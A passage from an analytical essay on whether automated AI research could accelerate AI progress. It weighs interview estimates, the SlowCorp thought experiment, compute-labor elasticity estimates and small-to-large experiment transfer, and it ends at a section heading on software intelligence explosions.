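Better chip designs could increase the supply of computing soonest because existing factories can make them. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, performance per chip would rise 1.6² ≈ 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. With 54% more chips made each year, new capacity would then grow about fourfold a year. That is probably too optimistic for the near term, because part of the past improvement came from new manufacturing processes and more memory, which better design can't supply, and every new chip still takes months to make.

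One reason to expect faster construction is that xAI finished its Colossus project in 122 days, which suggests that ordinary schedules could be much shorter. But xAI started with a disused factory and ran turbines without permits, so other builders may not be able to repeat it. Epoch AI adds that robots might speed up building work, that AI could improve project designs, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money. It still expects lead times to slow the growth of computing.

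Chip factories leave less room for AI to speed things up. By Wei's middle figures, a factory takes two and a half years to build and another one and a half to raise output. Raising output largely means finding out why dies fail, which AI engineers could help with. If they halved the time this takes, the total would fall from 4 years to 3.25, a speed-up of 1.2 times. Going much further would require pouring concrete and installing machines faster, and ASML's customers already wait 12 to 18 months for lithography equipment. Permits can take even longer. American environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and even if an AI wrote the application in an hour, the applicant would still have to wait for officials to decide.

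The length of each round of factory building matters as much as the number of robots. If each round doubles capacity and takes four years, capacity grows 19% a year. If robots cut the round to one year, capacity grows 100% a year. Growth speeds up in a similar way in Forethought's gradual scenario, where progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and the doubling time eventually falls to months. The first robot-built factories would still need tools from ordinary factories, so they would face today's lead times before they could reduce lead times for others.

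## How much faster would research go if researchers thought thirty times faster?

No laboratory has researchers who think thirty times as fast as people, so the evidence on this question consists of expert guesses and thought experiments. The most direct guesses come from Forethought's five interviews about a company with thirty copies of each employee, each thinking thirty times as fast, which would give it 900 times its usual cognitive labor. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses the same multiples to define a "superhuman coder", but its agents only need to be that fast at coding, and they use 5% of the company's computing power instead of running on extra chips.

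### What five researchers expected

Forethought asked the researchers how much faster the copies would have finished a project that they had once worked on. It also asked how long the company would need for the progress that AI would normally make in 3, 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods. The table converts their answers into speed-ups:

| Researcher | A past project | 3–5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30–60 years |
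|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5–10 | – |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, although Researcher 1 estimated only 1.5 times for three years of progress. If we take each person's estimate for the shortest period they discussed, the median is 3.3 times, a small speedup for 900 times the labor.

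Most of them said the reason was the time that experiments take to run. Researcher 2 listed four ways to make training more efficient: less precise arithmetic, better network designs, better data and better optimizers (the rules for updating a model's parameters). Each might double efficiency, for a sixteenfold gain together, but the company would still need chips to test them.

If thinking thirty times faster doubles the speed of research, Amdahl's law implies that computation takes up about 48% of the research cycle. For research to go twenty times faster, computation would have to take up less than 2%, which is hard to believe for a laboratory with a backlog of experiments. The high estimates must therefore assume that the copies learn more from each hour of computing.

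The researchers disagreed most about this. Researchers 1 and 5 thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10% to 15%, while Researchers 3 and 4 thought it would go at least twice as fast. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so anyone who could recognize them in advance would gain a lot.

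They also disagreed about management. One said companies already use their GPUs about as well as they can, at least for large experiments. Another said companies waste a lot because executives can't keep up with all the information and teams spend months on projects of doubtful value. AI workers that share the same weights might coordinate better.

The researchers' estimates of individual savings don't match their overall estimates well. Researcher 5's four sources of savings multiply to about 1.5 at most, but that researcher expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, compared with an overall estimate of 20. Some of the savings overlap, and the list leaves out some gains. For example, AI workers could write better prompts, fine-tune many specialized models or produce training data, none of which needs many large experiments. Even so, these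 estimates are rough impressions, not the output of a model.

The overall estimates also ask more of research than they seem to. Much of normal AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies can't speed up in this scenario. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fivefold and better methods are worth another threefold. Then methods have to make up for the computing that has not arrived yet:

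speed-up of methods = overall speed-up + (overall speed-up − 1) × ln 5 / ln 3

For AI to advance three times as fast overall, methods would have to improve about 5.9 times as fast. For a twentyfold speed-up, they would have to improve 48 times as fast. Even if every part of research went thirty times faster, including the computers, methods would improve only thirty times as fast, so faster thinking alone couldn't produce the twentyfold speed-up and the extra copies would have to contribute a lot too.

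Five interviews can show which limits practitioners think of first and where they disagree, but they can't establish a typical estimate. Even if Forethought had picked the five researchers at random, there would be only a 94% chance that the median researcher's answer lay between the lowest and highest of their answers. Forethought actually found them through its own professional networks, and it thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before the first reasoning models and before AI agents did much of the coding.

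### Other interviews and forecasts

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers which parts of their work AI would take over within five years. All eight expected engineering, such as coding and debugging, to be automated first. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single network component. Two predicted that agents would run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

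The optimists were closer to right about coding. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon run a well-defined experiment or fix a hard bug without help, but agents at the leading laboratories now do such work routinely. Researchers evidently find it hard to predict how AI will change their own jobs, which is a reason to be careful with Forethought's numbers too.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the largest set of interviews, conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing thought engineers could overcome the limit by building more, while others thought it might prevent explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies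 mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Field and colleagues didn't ask interviewees to estimate speed-ups, so their interviews can't narrow Forethought's range. They do show that people outside one group's contacts are also concerned about computing. The sample isn't representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who found the subject interesting were probably more likely to accept.

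In a small survey reported by METR (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress counted as tripling if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

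The experts' median probability that the pace would triple by the deadline was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups therefore doubted that even very good AI researchers would triple the pace by the deadline, whereas Forethought's median interviewee expected slightly more than a tripling. The two results may be compatible, because the forecasters had a deadline and were not told to assume 900 times the labor. When the experts assumed that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

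More recently, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, but about the value they get from current tools.

### A company that thinks slowly

In a 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how badly an AI company would do if its researchers were slower than today's. They compare three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100s for one calendar year.

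The table measures time as the staff experience it. To someone who thinks fifty times slower than a person, a year feels like a week. SlowCorp therefore gets fifty times as many chips for its week, and AutomatedCorp gets a fiftieth as many for its 50 years, which keeps the total computing time the same.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 1/50 | 1 | 50 |
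| Time available, as the staff experience it | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median researcher at a leading company | Like a leading company after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100s during that time | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

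Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its own year or less. On that guess, SlowCorp, with 1/250 of NormalCorp's labor and no outstanding people, would improve its algorithms at least ten times more slowly. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labor as NormalCorp, and all of its staff are outstanding. If having less speed, staff and talent slows research at least tenfold, having more should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would go about 20 times faster than NormalCorp's.

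Chan and colleagues also say that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they were ten times slower.

The argument is mainly a test of consistency. Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp must either accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp or explain why the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would make a bigger difference than the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

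The factor of 20 covers only algorithmic progress. With the growth rates used above, it would make AI as a whole advance about 8.7 times as fast, which is well within the range of estimates from Forethought's interviewees. Even allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Greenblatt and Lifland think a company like AutomatedCorp would probably make at least three years of overall progress in the first year after reaching that speed.

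### Do the two steps really match?

Slowing researchers down can change the pace of research much more than speeding them up. In the ten-day research cycle with four days of thinking, researchers who thought fifty times more slowly would need 206 days, about 21 times as long, while researchers who thought fifty times faster would speed up the cycle by a factor of only 1.6. Greenblatt and Lifland give a similar example from farming, in which a field with a hundredth of the water yields far less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps.

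Greenblatt and Lifland reply that humans have no reason to believe they are at the point where the gains run out. They imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people, whose best researchers match the median human researcher, and who have as much computing as human laboratories. These aliens could use the wheat argument to conclude that human speed wouldn't help them much, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people should expect the step from human researchers to faster ones to help about as much as the step from the aliens to humans, unless they know that their own position is different.

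The aliens' chips would be idle most of the time while someone wrote the next experiment, but researchers at real laboratories have more experiments ready than their chips can run. This suggests that human researchers are much closer than the aliens to the point where faster thinking stops helping, though it doesn't show that they have reached it. AI companies pay the best researchers enormous salaries, which would make little sense if better thinking added nothing.

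Greenblatt and Lifland also argue from history that research doesn't need chips and people within a narrow range of ratios. The computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If the ratio had to stay within a narrow range, extra chips should have become useless long ago.

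This reply is weaker if research needs near-frontier experiments, because these have grown in size along with the models. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 could have paid for about 13 runs that cost as much as GPT-4.5, or 1,300 experiments at 1% of that cost. If the budget and the cost of the largest run both grow tenfold, the company can still afford only 1,300 experiments at 1% of the new cost. On this view, the supply of useful experiments may have changed little since AlexNet, so history provides little evidence about what happens when labor grows 900-fold while the number of experiments stays the same.

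How much this matters depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought's interviewees pointed out that training models on people's ratings, which made GPT-3 and GPT-4 more useful, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all. A thousand tests on the earlier two could have led researchers to drop a good idea. But researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when models were tiny by current standards. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

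A laboratory could also plan to train its next model with a hundredth of the usual computing, which would let it run a hundred times as many experiments near that model's size. If algorithms improve threefold a year, making up for the hundredfold reduction in computing would take about 4.2 years. If the extra experiments made methods improve ten times as fast, it would take five months. This only works above the size at which models can do the task in question, because no number of experiments on GPT-2 would have produced a reasoning model.

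Another objection is that SlowCorp looks bad partly because it is badly organized. It has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp, and its staff have only a week to work out how to use them. A company that had always been this slow would have automated its routine tests and learned to finish large training runs in what its staff experience as a day. It would probably do much better than the SlowCorp that most readers picture. AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt, but it has 50 years of thinking time. The objection therefore weakens the case for the tenfold penalty from which Greenblatt and Lifland infer AutomatedCorp's prospects, but it doesn't imply that those prospects are worse.

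The table can also mislead readers about time, because fifty years with 200,000 chips sounds like enough for a five-year training run. In calendar time, that run would have to finish in five weeks on fifty times as many chips, which is possible only if its steps can run in parallel. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this apparent advantage and any trouble SlowCorp would have in splitting up its work.

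That instruction is hard to follow. Suppose instead that SlowCorp and NormalCorp both had 200,000 chips for 50 years, but SlowCorp's staff worked only four hours a year. They could start a long computing run, go home and read the results the next year. This SlowCorp has about as much labor as the first one and exactly as much computing, yet it seems much less hopeless. Readers who judge the original version harshly may be reacting to how rushed it is.

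Waiting for serial computation also affects the companies differently. A three-month run feels like less than two days at SlowCorp and like twelve and a half years at AutomatedCorp, where the wait could take up most of the time between one result and the next.

Given these objections, the symmetry argument provides no good reason to prefer a 20-fold speed-up to a 4-fold one. It still counts against anyone who thinks faster researchers would make almost no difference but can't say what would hold research back. Two plausible limits are the serial time of training runs and the number of near-frontier experiments, and laboratories could measure both.

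### Speed, number and judgment

Researchers are faster and more numerous in both Forethought's scenario and AutomatedCorp, but only AutomatedCorp's are also better. This difference may explain part of the gap between a typical interviewee's estimate and Greenblatt and Lifland's, because speed, number and quality help research in different ways.

The easiest thing for AI to supply is more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI agent used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

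Adding researchers helps least when chips are scarce, because most of the extra experiments they propose have to wait. Researchers also repeat one another's work. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore assume that a fiftyfold increase in staff is worth only about as much as a threefold increase in speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results.

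AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Thinking faster shortens every step that consists of thinking. It also lets researchers do more while they wait for experiments. A copy that thinks thirty times as fast could do seven and a half years of thinking during a three-month run. It could read every related paper and work out what each possible result would mean. This would save chips if it improved the next experiment, but at some point there is nothing more to learn without new data.

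Researchers with better judgment need fewer experiments for each success. Suppose that 5 of every 100 ideas work and that each idea takes one experiment to test. A laboratory that tests them all needs 20 experiments per success. Ten times as many researchers of the same quality would produce 1,000 ideas, 50 of which would work, so the laboratory would still need 20 experiments per success. If better researchers could reject 80% of the bad ideas without testing them and keep all the good ones, 24 of the original 100 ideas would remain, 5 of them good. Each success would then take 4.8 experiments, and the same chips would yield about four times as many working ideas.

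Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if computing is the limit and AI researchers have no better ideas than the best human researchers, a company should run no AI researchers and use all its chips for experiments. That goes too far, because even an ordinary AI researcher can save computing by finding bugs and stopping failing runs. But the article is probably right that large savings depend on predicting which experiments will work.

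Many researchers expect AI to find coming up with good research ideas harder than coding. In 15 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, the participant distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few. The student also said that models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

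However, Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations.

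## Can better thinking replace experiments?

Researchers with good judgment need fewer experiments for each discovery, so thinking can replace some computing. How far this can go when thinking is cheap and chips are scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution. Economists build that number into a production function, a formula that gives the output for any mix of inputs. Most people in this debate use the constant-elasticity function:

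*F* = [*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is cognitive labor. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting point. The elasticity is *σ*, and *ρ* is a more convenient way to write it. The function assumes the elasticity stays the same however lopsided the mix of compute and labor becomes.

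Let *K* and *L* both equal 1 today, so that *F* is 1 as well, and give them equal weight. At an elasticity of about 0.7 (0.714, to be exact), *ρ* is −0.4. Thirty times the labor on the same chips then gives

*F* = [0.5 + 0.5 × 30^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = 0.628^(−2.5) ≈ 3.2

Adding more labor shrinks the second term in the brackets toward zero, but the first term stays at 0.5, so research effort can't exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's level.

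| Elasticity | 30 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| About 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 12 | 300 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the function is the same as Amdahl's law, with computation as the half of the work that nobody can speed up. At 1, it becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which has no ceiling. Using 1 instead of 0.7 changes the result less than twofold with 30 times the labor, but sixfold with 900 times. At 0.7, raising compute's weight from one-half to two-thirds would lower the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8.

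The figure of 0.7 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which estimated how easily American manufacturers could replace workers with equipment. Epoch AI used the result as an example because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 5.

### An estimate from AI companies

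Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on changes in prices. A company gets the most research for its money when the last dollar spent on computing adds as much as the last dollar spent on staff. With the function above, this happens when

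*K*/*L* = [*γ*/(1 − *γ*) × *w*/*r*]^*σ*

where *w* is the price of labor and *r* the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, companies should buy more of it per researcher, and the size of the increase gives the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute, relative to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2-fold | Falls by two-thirds |
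| 1 | Rises 10-fold | Stays the same |
| 2.58 | Rises 380-fold | Rises 38-fold |

As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it per employee that Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would hardly hold back a laboratory with enough good researchers.

They then tried a different input. Because near-frontier experiments grow along with the models, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

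*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* accounts for experiments smaller than the full training run. If an experiment a thousandth the size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. With this input, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra thinking alone adds nothing.

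### Why the two estimates differ

Both numbers come from the same history, because computing became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, training runs grow a thousandfold, and companies use 380 times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold fall in price brings a 380-fold rise in use, so the elasticity is 2.58.

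Each near-frontier experiment, however, now needs a thousand times as much computing at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs a hundred times as much. The number of experiments per researcher falls to 380/1,000, or 0.38, of its earlier level. A hundredfold rise in price has therefore reduced use by less than a factor of three, an elasticity of only about 0.2. Companies seem to have kept paying for large experiments as the price rose, which is what they would do if they had no good substitute.

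The disagreement is therefore about what research needs, and more precise wage data would not settle it. Whitfill and Wu say that the raw-compute model is based on better data. But they point out that adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if that model were correct.

### Can the data support either estimate?

That last argument is weaker than it looks because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They had no figures for most companies and years, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Training compute is therefore part of the quantity they were trying to explain, and adding it as an explanation could change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were right. This overlap also helps explain why the near-frontier model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

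The assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments that year as for final runs. An error of that size would not affect the elasticity estimates if it were the same every year, because the method uses only proportional changes. But a drift in the ratio would change them a lot. If research compute in the example above had fallen tenfold relative to training compute, compute per researcher would have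 risen 38-fold instead of 380-fold. The first elasticity would drop from 2.58 to 1.58, and the second would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. If the ratio had risen instead, the two estimates would be even further apart. Nobody has published a series of figures that shows whether the ratio rose or fell.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The standard errors, which allow for such inaccuracies, are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the data cover only four companies.

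The estimates hold up in most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, they are 2.30 and −0.01. But the first estimate dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of computing for better algorithms, which make an experiment cheaper even if the rent on a GPU stays the same. The adjusted price fell further than the rental price, so the companies' response to it looks weaker. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. That ceiling would be around 300 times today's effort, too high to matter for a long time.

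Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. That seems right, because the paper shows that the answer depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments but can't show whether research does need them.

### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) collects the arguments against a tight limit. Economic estimates for other industries imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace. But the ratio of labor to capital in the underlying data typically varies only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula as far outside that range as a laboratory with 900 times the labor would be. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

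Davidson's other reasons do support a higher estimate. Factory data cover the hiring of more workers, while AI could also supply faster and better ones. In one survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. AI researchers can also run small versions of their experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent. They could look for improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model, and focus on whichever approach used the least computing.

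Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that when many workers arrive suddenly, they at first have to share the existing machines, but that people later invent ways of working that make better use of them. Davidson argues that very fast thinkers might reorganize research in days or weeks instead of years. They could certainly redesign their plans that quickly, but they would still need experiments to find out whether the new methods worked, so the speed of the chips would limit part of the adjustment.

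Davidson also thinks that low ceilings are implausible in themselves. A ceiling of ten would mean that trillions of superhuman researchers could not make algorithms improve more than ten times as fast as they do now. After considering what such researchers could do, he rejects this and concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

Forethought's own interviews give slightly less optimistic results. The median estimate, a 3.3-fold speed-up from 900 times the labor, would require methods to improve about 6.7 times as fast. If the pace of improvement is proportional to research effort and the two inputs have equal weight, this corresponds to an elasticity of 0.77 and a ceiling of about 10. The interviewees' lowest estimate, a twofold speed-up, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.65, and their highest, a 20-fold speed-up, to more than 1. Their estimates therefore cover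 nearly the whole disputed range.

### What the past decade implies

Greenblatt has also used the growth in computing since 2012 as an argument against a low elasticity. In this function, a shortage of either input limits the value of the other, so scarce labor makes additional chips less useful. Suppose the inputs had equal weight in 2012, the elasticity was about 0.7, and computing then grew ten-million-fold while labor grew a thousandfold. Doubling the computing today would add only about 1.5% to research effort, and a sensible company would spend about 2% of its research budget on it. But companies spend billions of dollars on research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing models.

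This is a strong objection to the raw-compute version of the function. Davidson accepted much of it and moved further toward a high elasticity. But he pointed out that the objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number may have changed little over that time.

With that input, the function fits the facts much better. If the number of experiments stayed the same and labor, adjusted for duplicated work, grew tenfold, an elasticity of 0.7 implies that companies should now spend about 72% of their research budgets on computing and 28% on people. The 28% is close to the estimate of a third for salaries, but the match may be a coincidence because the tenfold figure is a guess.

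Anyone who uses this reply to defend a low ceiling on how much labor can speed up research also has to accept that the ceiling is even lower. If computing already has 72% of the weight, unlimited labor could make research at most 2.3 times as fast. Most of Forethought's interviewees expected a larger speedup from only 900 times the labor.

Davidson thinks the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing. He argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly over the decade, and they did not. The growing number of researchers could have made up for the loss, so this argument isn't decisive. But it does count against an elasticity near zero, at which extra researchers could not have compensated for fewer experiments.

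Greenblatt has sketched another possibility, in which more computing would always speed up research but the gains from adding labor would level off. This would be consistent with chips never having lost their value in the past, and it would still limit what faster thinking could achieve.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If results from small models carried over reliably to large ones, a laboratory could run thousands of informative experiments on the chips it has, and the number of near-frontier runs would hardly matter. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this question of transfer a key crux of the debate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 said many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

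Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the most direct measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and compared how much computing each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements they tested by removing them one at a time saved less than half the computing, and the savings overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

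They also tested whether the savings in computing grow with scale. For most of the improvements, the savings did not grow, so a small experiment would have measured them correctly. The exception was the change from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computing that an LSTM did to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

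Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical for a notable model in 2023. They also estimated the gain from a second improvement whose value depends on scale, the switch from the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving in computing |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
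| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | About 3,400-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all known improvements together give small models less than a hundredfold gain. An earlier estimate that ignored scale put the gain for the whole field at 22,000-fold.

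The exact figures are uncertain because the transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the trends extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The general finding is more certain, since the transformer's advantage grew within the range the team tested. But it covers only training up to 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning, and the study relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the progress, and nobody knows how well those gains carry over from small models to large ones.

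The transformer was already well ahead in the small tests, so a researcher limited to small models would have picked the right design, though they would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales. Small tests are more misleading when a method starts out worse. Suppose that at 10^18 FLOP a new method needs twice as much computing as the old one, and that its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. It would break even at 10^19 FLOP and be 32 times as efficient at 10^24. A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't identify a real example.

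Better thinking might recover some of these methods. A researcher who also tested the new method at 10^17 FLOP would see its disadvantage shrinking and could estimate where the lines would cross. The Kaplan rule came from small models and gave bad advice about large ones, but later researchers traced much of the error to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period for models of every size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are unusually hard to tune, and that researchers may have to try hundreds of settings before the true trend appears. Those runs take little compute, so careful researchers could do many of them without a large cluster, but they would still need a large run to find out whether the trend continued.

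Even a perfect prediction can't replace the chips that a large model needs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas. In the usual one, capability is algorithmic quality times training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the laboratory also has more chips. Research could then go much faster and still produce no better models for a while.

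Past experience may make this problem look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale, because they expected to have more computing each year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for methods that do more with small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. We can't tell from Gundlach's results how many of those methods exist, because the results cover a period when the industry was looking for methods that work well at large scale.

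### Trials that could settle the matter

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than further analysis of the same data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggested testing how well algorithms carry over from small to large training runs, and how much progress comes from better data. They warned that a full answer about the largest models would require training a model that large, which few organizations can afford.

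Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of the test of scale. The randomized budgets are still only a proposal. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed a trial that varies both labor and computing among the evidence they want from laboratories, and noted that it would be expensive.

Researchers have run cheaper tests on AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks three times each after moving OpenAI's Codex agent from older GPUs to eight H100s. The average score of the agent's papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that poor experiment design was holding the agent back. That is plausible for a researcher this weak, but a stronger one might have used the extra computing power well. METR varied how much it spent on an agent trying to speed up the training of a small model, and the gains leveled off after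 a few thousand dollars. The budget covered both the agent's thinking and its experiments, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

A trial with people would need to give the groups very different amounts of computing. A reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that a fivefold cut in computing would about halve the speed of progress. With equal weights, the function predicts that such a cut would slow research by a factor of 2.2 at an elasticity of 1 and 2.5 at 0.7. A small trial could easily miss that difference because discoveries are so irregular. A thirtyfold cut would separate the predictions better, at 5.5 and 9.4, but few laboratories would take that many chips away from researchers chosen at random.

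The cheapest suggestion from Cunningham and colleagues is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Doubling one input would raise research effort 1.41-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38-fold at 0.7, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. But the survey could test Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, because at an elasticity of zero, doubling the researchers alone would add nothing.

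## Could AI progress keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips?

Replacing a laboratory's staff with fast AI copies would speed up research once. The pace could keep rising if the copies found algorithms that let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. This self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion. The feedback loop could be much faster than one that depends on chip production, which has to wait for factories.

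The loop works against diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

### When one improvement pays for the next

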